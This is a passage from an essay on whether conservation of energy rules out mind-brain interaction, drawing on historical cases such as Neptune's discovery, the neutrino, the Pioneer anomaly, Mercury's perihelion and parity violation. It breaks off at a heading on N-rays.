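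The philosopher C. J. Ducasse proposed in 1960 that when energy appears in one place, an equal amount might vanish somewhere else. This would keep total energy constant but still violate the local conservation law, which forbids energy from vanishing anywhere. Cucu and Pitts remark that the proposal adds a second violation to make up for the first.

Lowe once suggested that the mind might slightly change a constant of nature inside the brain, such as the charge on the electron. He hoped this would avoid creating energy. Cucu and Pitts test the idea on a simple field φ, a quantity with one value at each point, and let a constant k in its equation vary with time and place. Energy conservation then fails at a rate of ½φ² ∂k/∂t. This rate is zero wherever k is constant, but Lowe's proposal requires k to vary in brains.

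White suggests that minds have energy. If the energy in someone's brain rose whenever a certain mental event occurred, and nothing in the surroundings could account for it, we might conclude that the extra energy came from the mental event instead of giving up the law of conservation. Physicists have sometimes discovered new forms of energy in this way. Papineau objected that we have no reason to expect a special mental force to conserve energy. White answers that every basic force found so far does, so a mental one probably would too. He also notes that physicists have already had to add the two nuclear forces to the list of basic forces.

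Cucu and Pitts think talk of mental energy makes little sense without a rate of exchange between mental and physical energy. They ask how fast a belief or desire would have to change to offset the kinetic energy of a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second. They also think it unlikely that people's thoughts would always change in the way needed to keep total energy constant. To guarantee this, White would have to describe the mind with its own Lagrangian. The mind would then follow equations much like those for an electric field, and reasons and desires would seem to play no part in what it did.

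These are serious difficulties, but they don't show that White's proposal is impossible. Noether's converse rules out an influence that comes from outside the equations and varies with time or place. If the mind had its own terms in the Lagrangian, its influence could change from moment to moment while the laws stayed the same, just as one ball's influence on another does. These terms would be the "mental sector" that Carroll mentioned when he asked interactionists for equations. Nobody has written those equations down. If someone did, the mind would look much like another thing for physicists to study, although it would still count as non-physical in Montero's sense if it were fundamentally mental.

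### Butterfield on who has to show what

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield defends a form of physicalism, but he thinks the argument from energy conservation is a bad reason to believe it. In *Quantum Curiosities of Psychophysics* (1998), he says that the gains and losses of energy in brains might be too small to measure, or hard to measure for some other reason. He admits that this reply is weak, because he thinks interactionists have the burden of showing that such tiny changes are possible and even probable.

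This is consistent with Pitts, who puts the burden on the people who use the energy argument, because the two positions concern different claims. A physicalist who says that energy balances exactly in every brain has to support that claim, as does an interactionist who says that it fails to balance by an amount nobody has noticed. Maxwell's gun shows how a small addition of energy might have a large effect, but how small the addition could be in a neuron depends on how neurons work, and biologists have made estimates.

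Butterfield also remarks that the conservation of energy is "not sacrosanct". Physicists first stated the principle in the mid-nineteenth century. Serious physicists, including Niels Bohr, questioned it in the early years of quantum theory, and some still do. Quantum theory seems to imply that a measuring instrument's pointer can end up without a definite position. One group of physicists avoids this by adding to the theory a random process that constantly gives particles tiny jolts, which have almost no effect on a single particle but quickly force a large object into a definite state. The jolts slightly increase the system's energy. According to *Energy Conservation and Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics*, a 2021 blog post by Carroll, people who carry out quantum measurements will see energy appear not to be conserved in any version of the theory.

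These theories give interactionists little support, because the extra energy comes from random events that happen in rocks as well as brains and have nothing to do with what anyone wants. But the examples do show that physicists can consider a small failure of conservation of energy without thinking it would undermine the rest of physics, so the law is a poor basis for a proof that interactionism is impossible.

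Pitts deliberately leaves quantum theory out of his argument. He thinks it can only make interactionism easier to defend, so an objection that fails in classical physics would also fail in quantum physics.

### General relativity

Some dualists have defended their view by appealing to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In that theory matter can exchange energy with gravity, but the amount of gravitational energy at a given point depends on the coordinates a physicist chooses. Many physicists conclude that gravitational energy has no definite location, and some conclude that energy isn't conserved at all. Robin Collins argued in *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism* (2008) that the energy conservation objection to dualism therefore fails, because if the law already fails to hold in general relativity, a non-physical mind can't be ruled out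 for violating it.

In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, Pitts (2019) discusses this reply and argues that general relativity makes interactionism harder to defend. One reason is that the theory has more symmetries than earlier ones, so by Noether's theorem it should have more conservation laws. Mathematically, it has infinitely many, but physicists disagree about whether they describe anything real. Pitts is in the minority who think they do.

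Pitts's main objection doesn't depend on that dispute. Einstein's equations connect the curvature of space and time with the energy and momentum of matter. The Bianchi identities, which are purely mathematical, impose four conditions on the curvature at every point, so matter must satisfy matching conditions. An influence from outside physics would usually violate the conditions on matter. In the simplest case, where the mind's influence is a single number at each point, Pitts shows that the number would have to be the same everywhere and at all times. A human mind doesn't act on the whole universe throughout the universe's history, so the number must be zero, which means the mind has no influence.

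This argument doesn't beg the question the way Leibniz's does. In older theories, an outside push means that energy isn't conserved, but the equations still have a solution, as they did for the ball. In general relativity, the equations have no solution if a push of this simple kind varies with time or place.

The objection has limits. Pitts finds that Einstein's equations can exclude an influence described by up to four such numbers at each point, but they might not exclude a more complicated one. Nobody knows how many numbers it would take to describe a mind's effect on a brain, and Pitts doesn't claim that the simplest case is typical. In *On Two Slights to Noether's First Theorem* (2022), he says that wider beliefs about what the world is like tend to outweigh this objection. He also allows that quantum physics might change the result, because general relativity is a classical theory.

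## Apparent violations explained without changing the laws

Niels Bohr was ready to give up the strict conservation of energy in 1924 and again at the end of the decade, and both times the law turned out to hold. Several other observations that seemed to break a basic law were also explained without changing the law, and physicalists expect the same for any odd reading from a brain.

But someone who wants to keep a law can always suppose that something unseen makes up the difference. So for each case we need to know which law seemed to fail and by how much, who was ready to give it up, what others proposed instead, and what test supported that proposal without assuming the law holds.

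### Uranus and Neptune

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that earlier observers had recorded it as far back as 1690 but mistaken it for a star. With such a long record, astronomers expected to predict its path accurately using Newton's law, by which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Alexis Bouvard, who published tables of the planet's motion in 1821, could not fit the old and new observations to one orbit, so he used only the new ones. Within a few years, Uranus had departed from the orbit he calculated from those too.

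Krajnović (2020), in *John Couch Adams*, puts the error in Uranus's predicted position at up to 60 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), when astronomers could measure to within 5. The Cambridge mathematician John Couch Adams wrote in *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune* that by the mid-1840s the error was more than 120 arcseconds and growing. An error of 120 arcseconds is about a fifteenth of the width of the full moon.

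George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, was open to the idea that gravity works slightly differently at Uranus's distance from the Sun. Friedrich Bessel developed a theory in which Saturn's mass differs depending on whether it is pulling on Uranus or the Sun, but concluded that the theory failed. Other astronomers attributed Uranus's irregular motion to a collision with a comet, a thin medium that slowed the planet down, or a large unseen moon. Krajnović (2016) explains in *The contrivance of Neptune* that none of these fitted the observations.

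Adams and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier refused to change the law of gravitation until everything else had failed. Le Verrier's reason, quoted in Laskar's *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), was that people had blamed gravitation for unexplained motions before, and a closer look at the facts had always proved them wrong. This induction from the history of science served him well here but later misled him about Mercury.

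Both men calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory received a letter from Le Verrier on 23 September 1846 and searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They found a point of light that was not on their star chart, 52 arcminutes (just under one degree) from where Le Verrier had predicted. By the next night it had moved, as a planet would.

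Anyone with a good telescope could now see Neptune without relying on Newton's law. But Le Verrier's predicted orbit was badly wrong. He had put the planet at 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with a year of 217 Earth years, and the true figures are 30 and 165. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident" and doubted that Neptune caused the disturbances in Uranus's orbit.

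Krajnović defends the prediction. Le Verrier's orbit was wrong as a whole but came close to the real one around the time of the discovery. Peirce changed his mind after he used the orbit of Neptune's moon Triton to calculate the planet's mass and found that Neptune could explain the errors. The defenders of Newton's law needed this second check because a planet in roughly the right place might still have been too light to account for the errors.

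### Brownian motion

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw granules from pollen jiggle constantly in water. Earlier observers had often taken such motion for a sign of life. Brown tested powdered window glass, rocks of every age and a fragment of the Sphinx, and the grains all moved in the same way, so the motion was not evidence for a vital force.

*Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (Duplantier, 2007) describes how Brown also ruled out several ordinary causes. He shook water containing particles into almond oil, so that some droplets held only one particle. A lone particle moved as much as before, even though the oil almost stopped evaporation and there were no neighbours to attract or repel it.

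From the 1860s a few scientists suggested that water molecules were moving the particles by colliding with them. The biologist Karl von Nägeli objected that a particle weighs hundreds of millions of times as much as a molecule, and that so many collisions from all sides should cancel out. The Belgian Jesuit Ignace Carbonnelle answered that the collisions cancel almost completely on a large surface, but a small enough surface receives too few of them to cancel, so the particle is pushed slightly harder from one side and then from another.

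This explanation seemed to break the second law of thermodynamics. As most physicists understood the law, heat in a body at uniform temperature cannot turn into motion unless something else changes too. Yet friction with the water turns a particle's motion into heat, and the molecules turn heat back into motion, indefinitely. The French physicist Léon Gouy, who studied the motion closely in 1888, later noticed the conflict. The law as stated allowed no exceptions, even for tiny amounts of energy. At room temperature, the average energy of a particle's motion through the water is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

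The mathematician Henri Poincaré took the problem seriously in a 1904 lecture, *The Present and the Future of Mathematical Physics* (1906). James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a demon that could sort single molecules and so undo the effects of the second law. Poincaré said we no longer needed the demon's eyes to see this happen, because "our microscope suffices".

Poincaré also described an explanation that Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had already proposed, that the second law is statistical. When a drop of wine falls into a glass of water, the two mix. The molecules could separate again, but this is so improbable that nobody will ever see it. If they were right, we should expect small exceptions to the law in very small systems.

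In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how large these exceptions should be. If x is how far a particle drifts along one direction in a time t, the average of x² is:

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity of the liquid, a the particle's radius and N Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole (a standard quantity of any substance). The typical distance therefore grows with the square root of time. For a particle one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, Einstein predicted a distance of about 0.8 micrometres in one second and 6 micrometres in one minute.

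This also explains why earlier attempts to measure the particles' speed had failed. An observer who checked a particle every second would get an average speed eight times as high as one who checked every minute. Einstein told experimenters to measure distance instead.

Jean Perrin did so from 1908 with tiny spheres of gamboge, a plant gum. He confirmed the square-root rule and used it to calculate N as about 7 × 10²³. Max Planck had already obtained about 6.2 × 10²³ by an unrelated method, from the radiation of hot bodies. *100 years of Einstein's theory of Brownian motion* attributes the acceptance of the molecular theory more to this sort of agreement between many methods than to any single experiment of Perrin's.

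Brownian motion barely counts as a case in which the law stayed the same. Physicists kept Maxwell and Boltzmann's statistical version of the second law of thermodynamics, but they had to give up the version without exceptions, which many of them had believed.

### The heat of radium

Marie and Pierre Curie announced the discovery of radium in 1898. It gave off radiation for years without visibly changing, but the energy seemed negligible until Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured its heat in 1903. They found that a gram of radium releases about 100 calories an hour, enough to melt more than its own weight of ice. Burning a gram of coal releases about 8,000 calories in total, while a gram of radium releases that much in less than four days and then continues at about the same rate.

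If the heat came from nowhere, energy was not conserved. Poincaré listed conservation of energy among the principles in danger, and said the journals were full of the matter. Marie Curie had suggested in 1898 that space might be full of unknown rays that only the heaviest elements absorb. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy thought instead that the energy came from inside the atoms, which were changing into other elements.

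In his lecture Poincaré credited a similar account to the chemist William Ramsay. The change in the radium would have to release a million times as much heat as any known change, and the radium would be used up in 1,250 years, which was too long for anyone to wait to see if the heat ran out. Poincaré hoped that this explanation was right, but he warned that having many explanations was no comfort, because we couldn't be sure that any of them was good until one had displaced the others.

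Chemists could already test whether atoms were changing into other atoms by looking for the products. In 1903 Ramsay and Soddy collected the gas from a radium compound and found helium in it. Rutherford and Howard Barnes then separated radium from the radioactive gas it produces, now called radon. The gas gave off much of the heat, which faded over days in step with its radioactivity. Both findings fitted the idea that atoms were breaking up, and neither depended on adding up energy.

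Conservation of energy therefore still held, but conservation of mass no longer held as a separate law. In 1905 Einstein argued that a body loses mass when it gives off energy, and he suggested that this might be tested with radium salts.

### Energy conserved only on average

In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average over many atomic events, not in each one. They wanted to avoid Einstein's idea that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. Arthur Compton had recently found that X-rays lose energy when they scatter off electrons, as if individual X-ray quanta had collided with the electrons.

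Bohr, Kramers and Slater treated the X-rays as a continuous wave that all the atoms scatter together. Electrons would recoil only occasionally, at random. A single recoil could then create energy that no X-ray had lost, and energy would be conserved only on average over many events. *The Road to Stueckelberg's Covariant Perturbation Theory* reports that the idea of conserving energy only on average came from Bohr and Kramers, and that Slater at first rejected it.

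The proposal made a clear prediction. If electrons recoil at random, a recoil should coincide with the scattering of an X-ray only by chance, whereas if each scattering is a collision, the two should happen together. In Berlin, Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger set up one counter for the electrons and another for the scattered X-rays, and counted how often both responded within a thousandth of a second. *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi* (2011) reports that, on Bohr's theory, the chance of seeing as many coincidences as they did was only 1 in 400,000.

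Compton and Alfred Simon also photographed the tracks of the electrons in a cloud chamber in 1925, and found that energy and momentum balanced in the individual collisions. These two experiments defeated the theory within about a year. Bohr and his colleagues had offered a specific alternative that a laboratory could check, and we can hardly ask more of an opponent of a conservation law. But the experiments tested only X-rays and electrons, so Bohr could still wonder whether the law held inside the atomic nucleus.

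### The missing energy in beta decay

In beta decay, a nucleus changes into a nucleus of another element and emits an electron. If nothing else comes out, conservation of energy and momentum determine how the two share the energy released. The electron, being much lighter, should take nearly all of it, and every electron from the same kind of nucleus should have the same energy.

In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons emitted in beta decay had every energy from almost nothing up to a maximum. Lise Meitner insisted that they all started out with the same energy and that some lost energy on their way out of the atom. *James Chadwick* (2020), an article on the physicist's career, notes that she argued from the conservation of energy and blamed the experiments.

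Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this in 1927. They put radium E, now called bismuth-210, inside a calorimeter, a heat-measuring device that absorbed all the electrons. *NEUTRINOS* (2016) gives the electrons' maximum energy as 1,050 thousand electron volts (keV) and their average as 390 keV. If Meitner was right, any energy the electrons lost on the way would also become heat, so each decay should produce 1,050 keV. If the electrons left the nucleus with different energies, the heat per decay should match the average. The measured heat matched the average, so about 660 of the 1,050 keV, or 63 percent, had disappeared.

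Wolfgang Pauli did not believe the result at first. In a 1929 letter to Oskar Klein, printed in German in *Proceedings "Neutrino Astrophysics"*, he said he was fairly sure that gamma rays, a penetrating form of radiation, were responsible. He thought the people measuring the heat were somehow cheating and had missed the gamma rays only through clumsiness. Ellis and Wooster had mentioned that gamma rays could escape from their calorimeter. But Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann repeated the experiment, confirmed the result and found no sign of the gamma rays that Pauli's explanation required.

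Bohr was ready to conclude that energy is conserved only on average in beta decay. Physicists then believed that nuclei contained electrons, and quantum theory could not explain how anything so light stayed in so small a space. Since the known theory already seemed to fail inside the nucleus, Bohr saw little reason to trust the conservation of energy there. Interactionists make a similar argument about brains when they say that physicists have tested their laws mostly elsewhere.

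Pauli thought Bohr was on completely the wrong track. In a letter to a meeting in Tübingen on 4 December 1930, he proposed a "desperate remedy": a second particle, light and without charge, might leave the nucleus along with the electron. The energies of the two would always add up to the same total, so when an electron came out slowly, the other particle would have taken more of the energy.

Pauli also hoped, wrongly, that the particle would solve a puzzle about the nitrogen nucleus. Physicists thought the nucleus contained 14 protons and 7 electrons, or 21 particles, but it behaved as if it had an even number. An odd number of Pauli's particles would have made the total even. After Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, physicists realized that the nucleus contains 7 protons and 7 neutrons. Pauli had called his own particle a neutron, so it was renamed the neutrino.

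In 1930 the slow electrons fitted both Bohr's idea that energy is conserved only on average and Pauli's idea that the electron shares a fixed amount of energy with a second particle. But under Pauli's idea no electron can ever have more than that fixed amount, while Bohr's gives no reason for such a limit. In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott compared two routes by which the same radioactive bismuth turns into the same lead, each including one beta decay. The total energies of the two routes agree, at about 11.2 million electron volts in modern figures, only if we count the maximum energy for each beta decay instead of the average.

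Enrico Fermi turned Pauli's idea into a theory in 1934. He supposed that the electron and the neutrino do not exist until the nucleus decays, just as an atom does not contain light before it shines. If Q is the energy available, and an electron comes out with momentum p and energy E, the number of electrons at each momentum is roughly:

N(p) ∝ p²(Q − E)²

This leaves out the pull of the nucleus on the electron and assumes that the neutrino has almost no mass. The formula gives the whole shape of Chadwick's spectrum, including its fall to zero when the electron takes all the energy. *Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande* (2020) notes that Fermi also worked out how the shape near that end would depend on the neutrino's mass. By 1936 Bohr had accepted that energy is conserved in beta decay, although nobody had detected a neutrino.

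### Detecting the neutrino

Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated in 1934 that a neutrino could pass through about 10¹⁶ kilometres of solid matter, or a thousand light years, before it hit anything. They concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino".

Nuclear reactors changed this, because they produce neutrinos in enormous numbers. Clyde Cowan, Frederick Reines and colleagues put tanks of water near the Savannah River reactor in South Carolina, where about ten trillion neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos) passed through every square centimetre each second. Very occasionally, one should hit a proton in the water and turn it into a neutron and a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart.

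The positron meets an electron almost at once, and the two annihilate in a burst of gamma rays. A few millionths of a second later, an atom of cadmium, which the team had dissolved in the water, absorbs the neutron and gives off a second burst. In 1956 Cowan and Reines reported about three of these pairs of bursts an hour. The signal was much weaker when the reactor was off. It also fell when they replaced some of the water with heavy water, which contains fewer of the protons needed for the reaction.

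Pauli's neutrino was more than an excuse for the energy missing from beta decay because it could affect other things. If it had been able to carry off energy but never affect anything else, "a neutrino took the energy" would have told physicists no more than "the energy is missing". Poincaré had made this point in 1904 about people who wanted to save the law of action and reaction by imagining hidden motions in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They could invent a motion to balance whatever anyone observed, and he wrote of such a principle that "if it can explain anything, it will allow us to foretell nothing". Cowan and Reines detected the neutrino by its effect on a proton, metres from the decay that had produced it, and they did not have to assume that energy balances in beta decay.

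The test took 26 years, but physicists had reason to believe in the neutrino before then. Pauli had asked in his letter how experimenters might detect the particle, and Fermi's theory had already predicted things that Pauli had not built into his proposal. An untested proposal can therefore be worth keeping for a long time, but it needs to make further predictions.

White's suggestion that minds have their own energy, which makes up for any gain or loss in the brain, closely resembles Pauli's. But Pauli was explaining a loss that others had measured, and he could say how much energy the neutrino took each time. White has no measured gain or loss to explain. White might answer that we have a second way to detect mental events, because we experience them. Experience would provide a real test if, for example, the strength of someone's headache predicted how much energy would appear in their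 brain. A physicalist who attributes an odd brain reading to some unknown physical cause needs the same kind of test.

### The Pioneer spacecraft

More recently, physicists had to decide whether a hidden cause or a new law explained the motion of two spacecraft. NASA launched Pioneer 10 in 1972 and Pioneer 11 in 1973, and as they left the solar system they slowed down slightly more than gravity could explain. *Study of the anomalous acceleration of Pioneer 10 and 11* (Anderson, Laing and colleagues, 2002) reports an extra acceleration towards the Sun of 8.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, give or take 15 percent, measured from the frequency of the spacecraft's radio signals. This is less than a ten-billionth of gravity at the Earth's surface, but over a year it would leave a spacecraft about 435 kilometres short of its predicted position.

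According to *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly* (Turyshev, Toth and colleagues, 2012), many people thought the unexplained slowing of the Pioneer spacecraft meant that the law of gravity was breaking down in the outer solar system. Others suspected that heat was the cause. The spacecraft got their electricity from plutonium, which gave off about 2,500 watts of heat, and anything that radiates heat recoils very slightly in the opposite direction. If only about 65 watts more went away from the Sun than towards it, the recoil would account for all of the slowing.

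Anderson, Lau and colleagues, who had measured the acceleration, at first rejected the heat explanation, arguing in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly* that the data did not support the heat models others had proposed. But *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* set out in advance what evidence would favour heat. The plutonium has a half-life of 87.74 years, so a push from its heat should slowly fade. No fading had appeared in eleven and a half years of data, but it might be detectable in thirty years of data.

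Researchers recovered old tracking data and found that the acceleration did fade. It halved in about 29 years, faster than the plutonium decayed. This makes sense if part of the push came from the electrical equipment, because the electrical power fell faster than the plutonium's heat.

Turyshev and colleagues then estimated the push in two ways. They built a computer model of Pioneer 10 from its blueprints, dividing its surface into about 3,300 pieces, and calculated the push from the temperature and power readings the spacecraft had sent back. They also calculated, from the tracking data alone, what push would best fit the spacecraft's path. The first figure was about 80 percent of the second. The gap was within the margin of error, which came mostly from not knowing how years of sunlight had changed the paint on the generators. Modenini and Tortora (2013), in *Pioneer 10 and 11 orbit determination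 analysis shows no discrepancy*, made their own heat model and also needed no unknown acceleration.

*On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015), however, attributes only about 12 percent of the effect to heat and considers the rest unexplained. That figure is the average of two estimates, one of which is only 6 percent. The fading of the effect is evidence against so small a share, unless the unknown force happened to fade at about the same rate as the heat. Turyshev and colleagues point out that heating a copy of a generator in a vacuum chamber and measuring how the paint behaves would reduce the largest uncertainty in their model without using the spacecraft's path.

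## Apparent violations that changed the laws, and others that were errors

Astronomers kept Newton's law of gravitation when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and physicists were right to keep it when the Pioneer spacecraft strayed from their predicted paths. But many of the best physicists of Newton's day were certain that one body can move another only by touching it, and his law broke that rule.

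### Gravity as an occult quality

Descartes and his followers explained all change in nature by the impact of bodies on each other's surfaces. Newton claimed in his *Principia* (1687) that the Sun attracts the Earth across millions of miles, but he didn't say how. Leibniz and the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens objected that bodies act only by contact, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy*. In 1693 Leibniz wrote to Newton that a moving fluid must be carrying the planets round. Newton replied that such a fluid would disturb the planets and comets, whose motions followed precisely from gravity alone. He said he would not object if someone found a fluid that explained gravity without disturbing them.

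In 1712 Leibniz called gravity without a mechanism "an unreasonable and occult quality", meaning a hidden power of the kind medieval philosophers had appealed to. In 1716 he complained that Newton had revived such qualities "under the specious name of forces" (quoted in Kochiras 2019, *Newton's Quandary about Action at a Distance*). Elisabeth had raised a similar objection to Descartes's account of the soul, which was also supposed to move matter without touching it.

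Newton drafted an answer to Leibniz but never published it. He said that nobody had explained hardness or inertia mechanically either, yet nobody called them miracles. He added that Leibniz himself would hardly say thinking is mechanical. Newton was right that every explanation must stop somewhere, and that Leibniz had stopped at properties he couldn't explain. But anyone can declare a favourite power basic and refuse to explain it. Newton's force deserved to be taken more seriously because he could calculate the motions of the planets, the comets and the tides with one formula.

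Newton seems to have been uneasy about gravity acting at a distance. In a letter to the theologian Richard Bentley, he called it "so great an absurdity" that one body should act on another through empty space with nothing to carry the force. He left open whether the cause of gravity was material or immaterial. Historians disagree about what he believed, and *Gravity and De gravitatione* argues that he did accept action at a distance and that scholars have given this letter too much weight.

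The philosopher John Locke wrote that "bodies operate by impulse and nothing else", and the bishop Edward Stillingfleet objected that this left no room for the human will to move the body. Locke answered publicly that he still could not conceive of any other way for bodies to act, but that Newton's book had convinced him there was one. He promised to correct the passage in his next edition. Locke was right to put the evidence ahead of what he could imagine, and an interactionist can fairly cite him when someone demands a mechanism for the mind's action on the brain. However, Locke was persuaded by a law that people had checked against astronomical observations, and interactionists have no comparably tested law.

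The end of the contact rule also removed an argument for causal closure. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, explains that Leibniz's physics implied closure, because only impacts could change how a body moved and the laws of impact fixed the result. Newton's physics left the list of forces open, and his followers added magnetic and chemical forces, then vital and mental ones. Papineau therefore has to rely on much later evidence from physiology to exclude mental forces.

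Leibniz was partly right. In Einstein's theory of gravity, a change in the Sun's position affects the Earth about eight minutes later, because the disturbance travels at the speed of light. So physicists eventually gave up instant action at a distance, though they never went back to explaining gravity by collisions.

### Electromagnetism as a new basic element

By the nineteenth century most physicists had grown used to forces that act across space, but many still hoped to explain electricity, magnetism and light by the motion of hidden matter. In 1861 and 1862 Maxwell pictured a magnetic field as a mass of tiny whirlpools in the ether, separated by small particles that turned like idle wheels in a machine. From this model he calculated that waves in the ether should travel at a speed within about 2 percent of the measured speed of light, and concluded that light consists of such waves. A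 few years later he published the theory again without the whirlpools and particles.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, complained in lectures in 1884 that he could not understand the electromagnetic theory of light because he could not make a complete mechanical model of it. Other physicists came to care less about having such a model. Heinrich Hertz, who produced and detected radio waves in the late 1880s, wrote that Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations. In 1905 Einstein dropped the ether as unnecessary. Physicists now treat electric charge as a basic property of particles and the electromagnetic field as existing in its own right, rather than as motion in some other material.

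No observation forced them to do this. Poincaré showed in 1890 that if a phenomenon has one complete mechanical explanation, it has infinitely many, so a determined mechanist could always have kept looking. Physicists stopped because they could make all the predictions from the equations, and the models added nothing. Some philosophers hope that consciousness will enter science in the same way. But physicists accepted charge and fields partly because Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves, which nobody had detected until Hertz did, and not merely because mechanical explanations had failed.

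### Mercury and Vulcan

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves a little further round on each orbit. Seen from the Earth, it moves about 5,599 arcseconds a century. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) attributes about 5,026 of these to the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the direction astronomers measure from. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 more. Newton's law doesn't explain the remaining 43 or so arcseconds a century, less than 1 percent of the total.

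Le Verrier discovered the problem in 1859. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* gives his figure as 38 arcseconds, which the American astronomer Simon Newcomb corrected to 42.95 in 1882. Le Verrier had found Neptune by assuming Newton's law was correct, and he now suggested that an unseen planet orbited the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor called Lescarbault soon reported that he had seen a planet cross the Sun. Laskar recounts that Le Verrier inspected the doctor's instruments and questioned him in detail before presenting the sighting to the Academy of Sciences in January 1860. He named the planet Vulcan and kept looking for it, but never found it.

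Other people reported seeing Vulcan over the following decades. The best time to look was during a total eclipse, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) mentions eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 that were partly a search for the planet, but none of them found it. The Vulcan that people thought they had seen was also too small to cause the whole shift in Mercury's perihelion, at about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that the planet would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have noticed a planet that large in ancient times.

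Another way out was to change the law. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury would behave as observed if gravity weakened with the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. Under such a law every orbit shifts by the same small angle each time round, whatever its size:

shift per orbit = 180° × 0.00000016 ≈ 0.104 arcseconds

Hall chose his number to fit Mercury, which goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, and this gives the 43 arcseconds. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so with the same number its orbit should shift by an extra 139 arcseconds. By 1903 Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion accurately enough to show that there was no such shift. This was the first time anyone could test Hall's number on something other than Mercury.

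Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right answer in November 1915. If M is the Sun's mass, G the constant of gravitation, c the speed of light, a the average of Mercury's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and e a measure of how stretched its orbit is, the extra shift in each orbit (in radians) is:

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 42.98 a century. Astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. He had rejected an earlier version of his theory partly because it gave only 18 arcseconds a century. The final theory also predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as a Newtonian calculation gives, and British astronomers found roughly that amount at the eclipse of 1919. This new prediction seems to have influenced the early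 debates over relativity more than Mercury did.

Le Verrier reasoned in the same way about Uranus and Mercury, and was right only about Uranus. I would not call his mistake about Mercury a blunder, since astronomers could look for the planet he proposed, and did. For 56 years they had a measured failure of Newton's law and no acceptable replacement, so a demand like Carroll's for equations would have been premature. But they could all measure the discrepancy, and they agreed on its size to within a few arcseconds.

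### Parity

Physicists also once thought that parity was conserved, meaning that if a process can happen, its mirror image can happen too, and equally often. *The Fall of Parity*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that physicists used to rank parity alongside energy, momentum and electric charge as a conserved quantity.

In the 1950s physicists were puzzled by a short-lived particle, the K meson, which sometimes decayed into two pi mesons and sometimes into three. These two outcomes have opposite parity. If parity is conserved, one particle can't do both, so there had to be two kinds of K meson that were identical in every other way. In 1956 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the experimental evidence that parity is conserved. They found good evidence for the strong force, which holds nuclei together, but no experiment had tested it for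 the weak force, which causes beta decay and the decay of the K meson.

Lee and Yang proposed several experiments, and Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University carried out one of them with a team at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. It used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal whose nuclei spin and give off electrons. Suppose a nucleus spins anticlockwise, seen from above, and sends most of its electrons downwards. In an upright mirror, it spins clockwise and still sends most of them downwards. If that mirror image is turned upside down, it spins anticlockwise but sends most of its electrons upwards. If a process and its mirror image follow the same laws, a large number of nuclei that all spin anticlockwise must send as many electrons up as down.

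It was hard to make the nuclei spin the same way because heat constantly knocks them out of line. According to NIST's *The Reversal of Parity Law in Nuclear Physics*, the team put the cobalt in a 50-micrometre layer on the surface of a crystal, cooled the crystal to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero, and lined up the nuclei with a magnetic field. A second crystal, 2 centimetres above the cobalt, flashed whenever an electron hit it, and a plastic rod carried the flashes out to a counter. Two other counters measured gamma rays, which showed how well the nuclei were aligned.

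On 27 December 1956 the count of electrons started high and fell to its ordinary level as the crystal warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment. When the team cooled the crystal again and reversed the field, the count started low and rose to the same level. More electrons were coming out against the direction of the spin than along it. (By convention, the spin of a nucleus turning anticlockwise, seen from above, points up.) The team then tried cobalt-58, which emits positrons instead of electrons, and found that these came out mostly the other way, as the new theory predicted.

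Few physicists had expected this. The American Physical Society's *National Bureau of Standards* reports that Richard Feynman lost a $50 bet on parity. Pauli, who had been right to defend the conservation of energy in beta decay, was just as confident about parity, but wrong. Yet physicists accepted the result almost at once, partly because Leon Lederman's group at Columbia found the same asymmetry in the decay of other particles. The team published in 1957, and Lee and Yang received the Nobel Prize that year.

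Parity is probably the best precedent for the interactionist's claim that a law can fail where physicists haven't looked, even if it holds everywhere they have. The law's success with one force turned out to be poor evidence about another. But Lee and Yang began with a puzzle about K mesons that was hard to explain under the old law, and they said which measurements would settle the question. Wu's team could reverse the asymmetry by reversing a magnet, so they did not need to find a tiny effect in a complicated system.

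### N-rays

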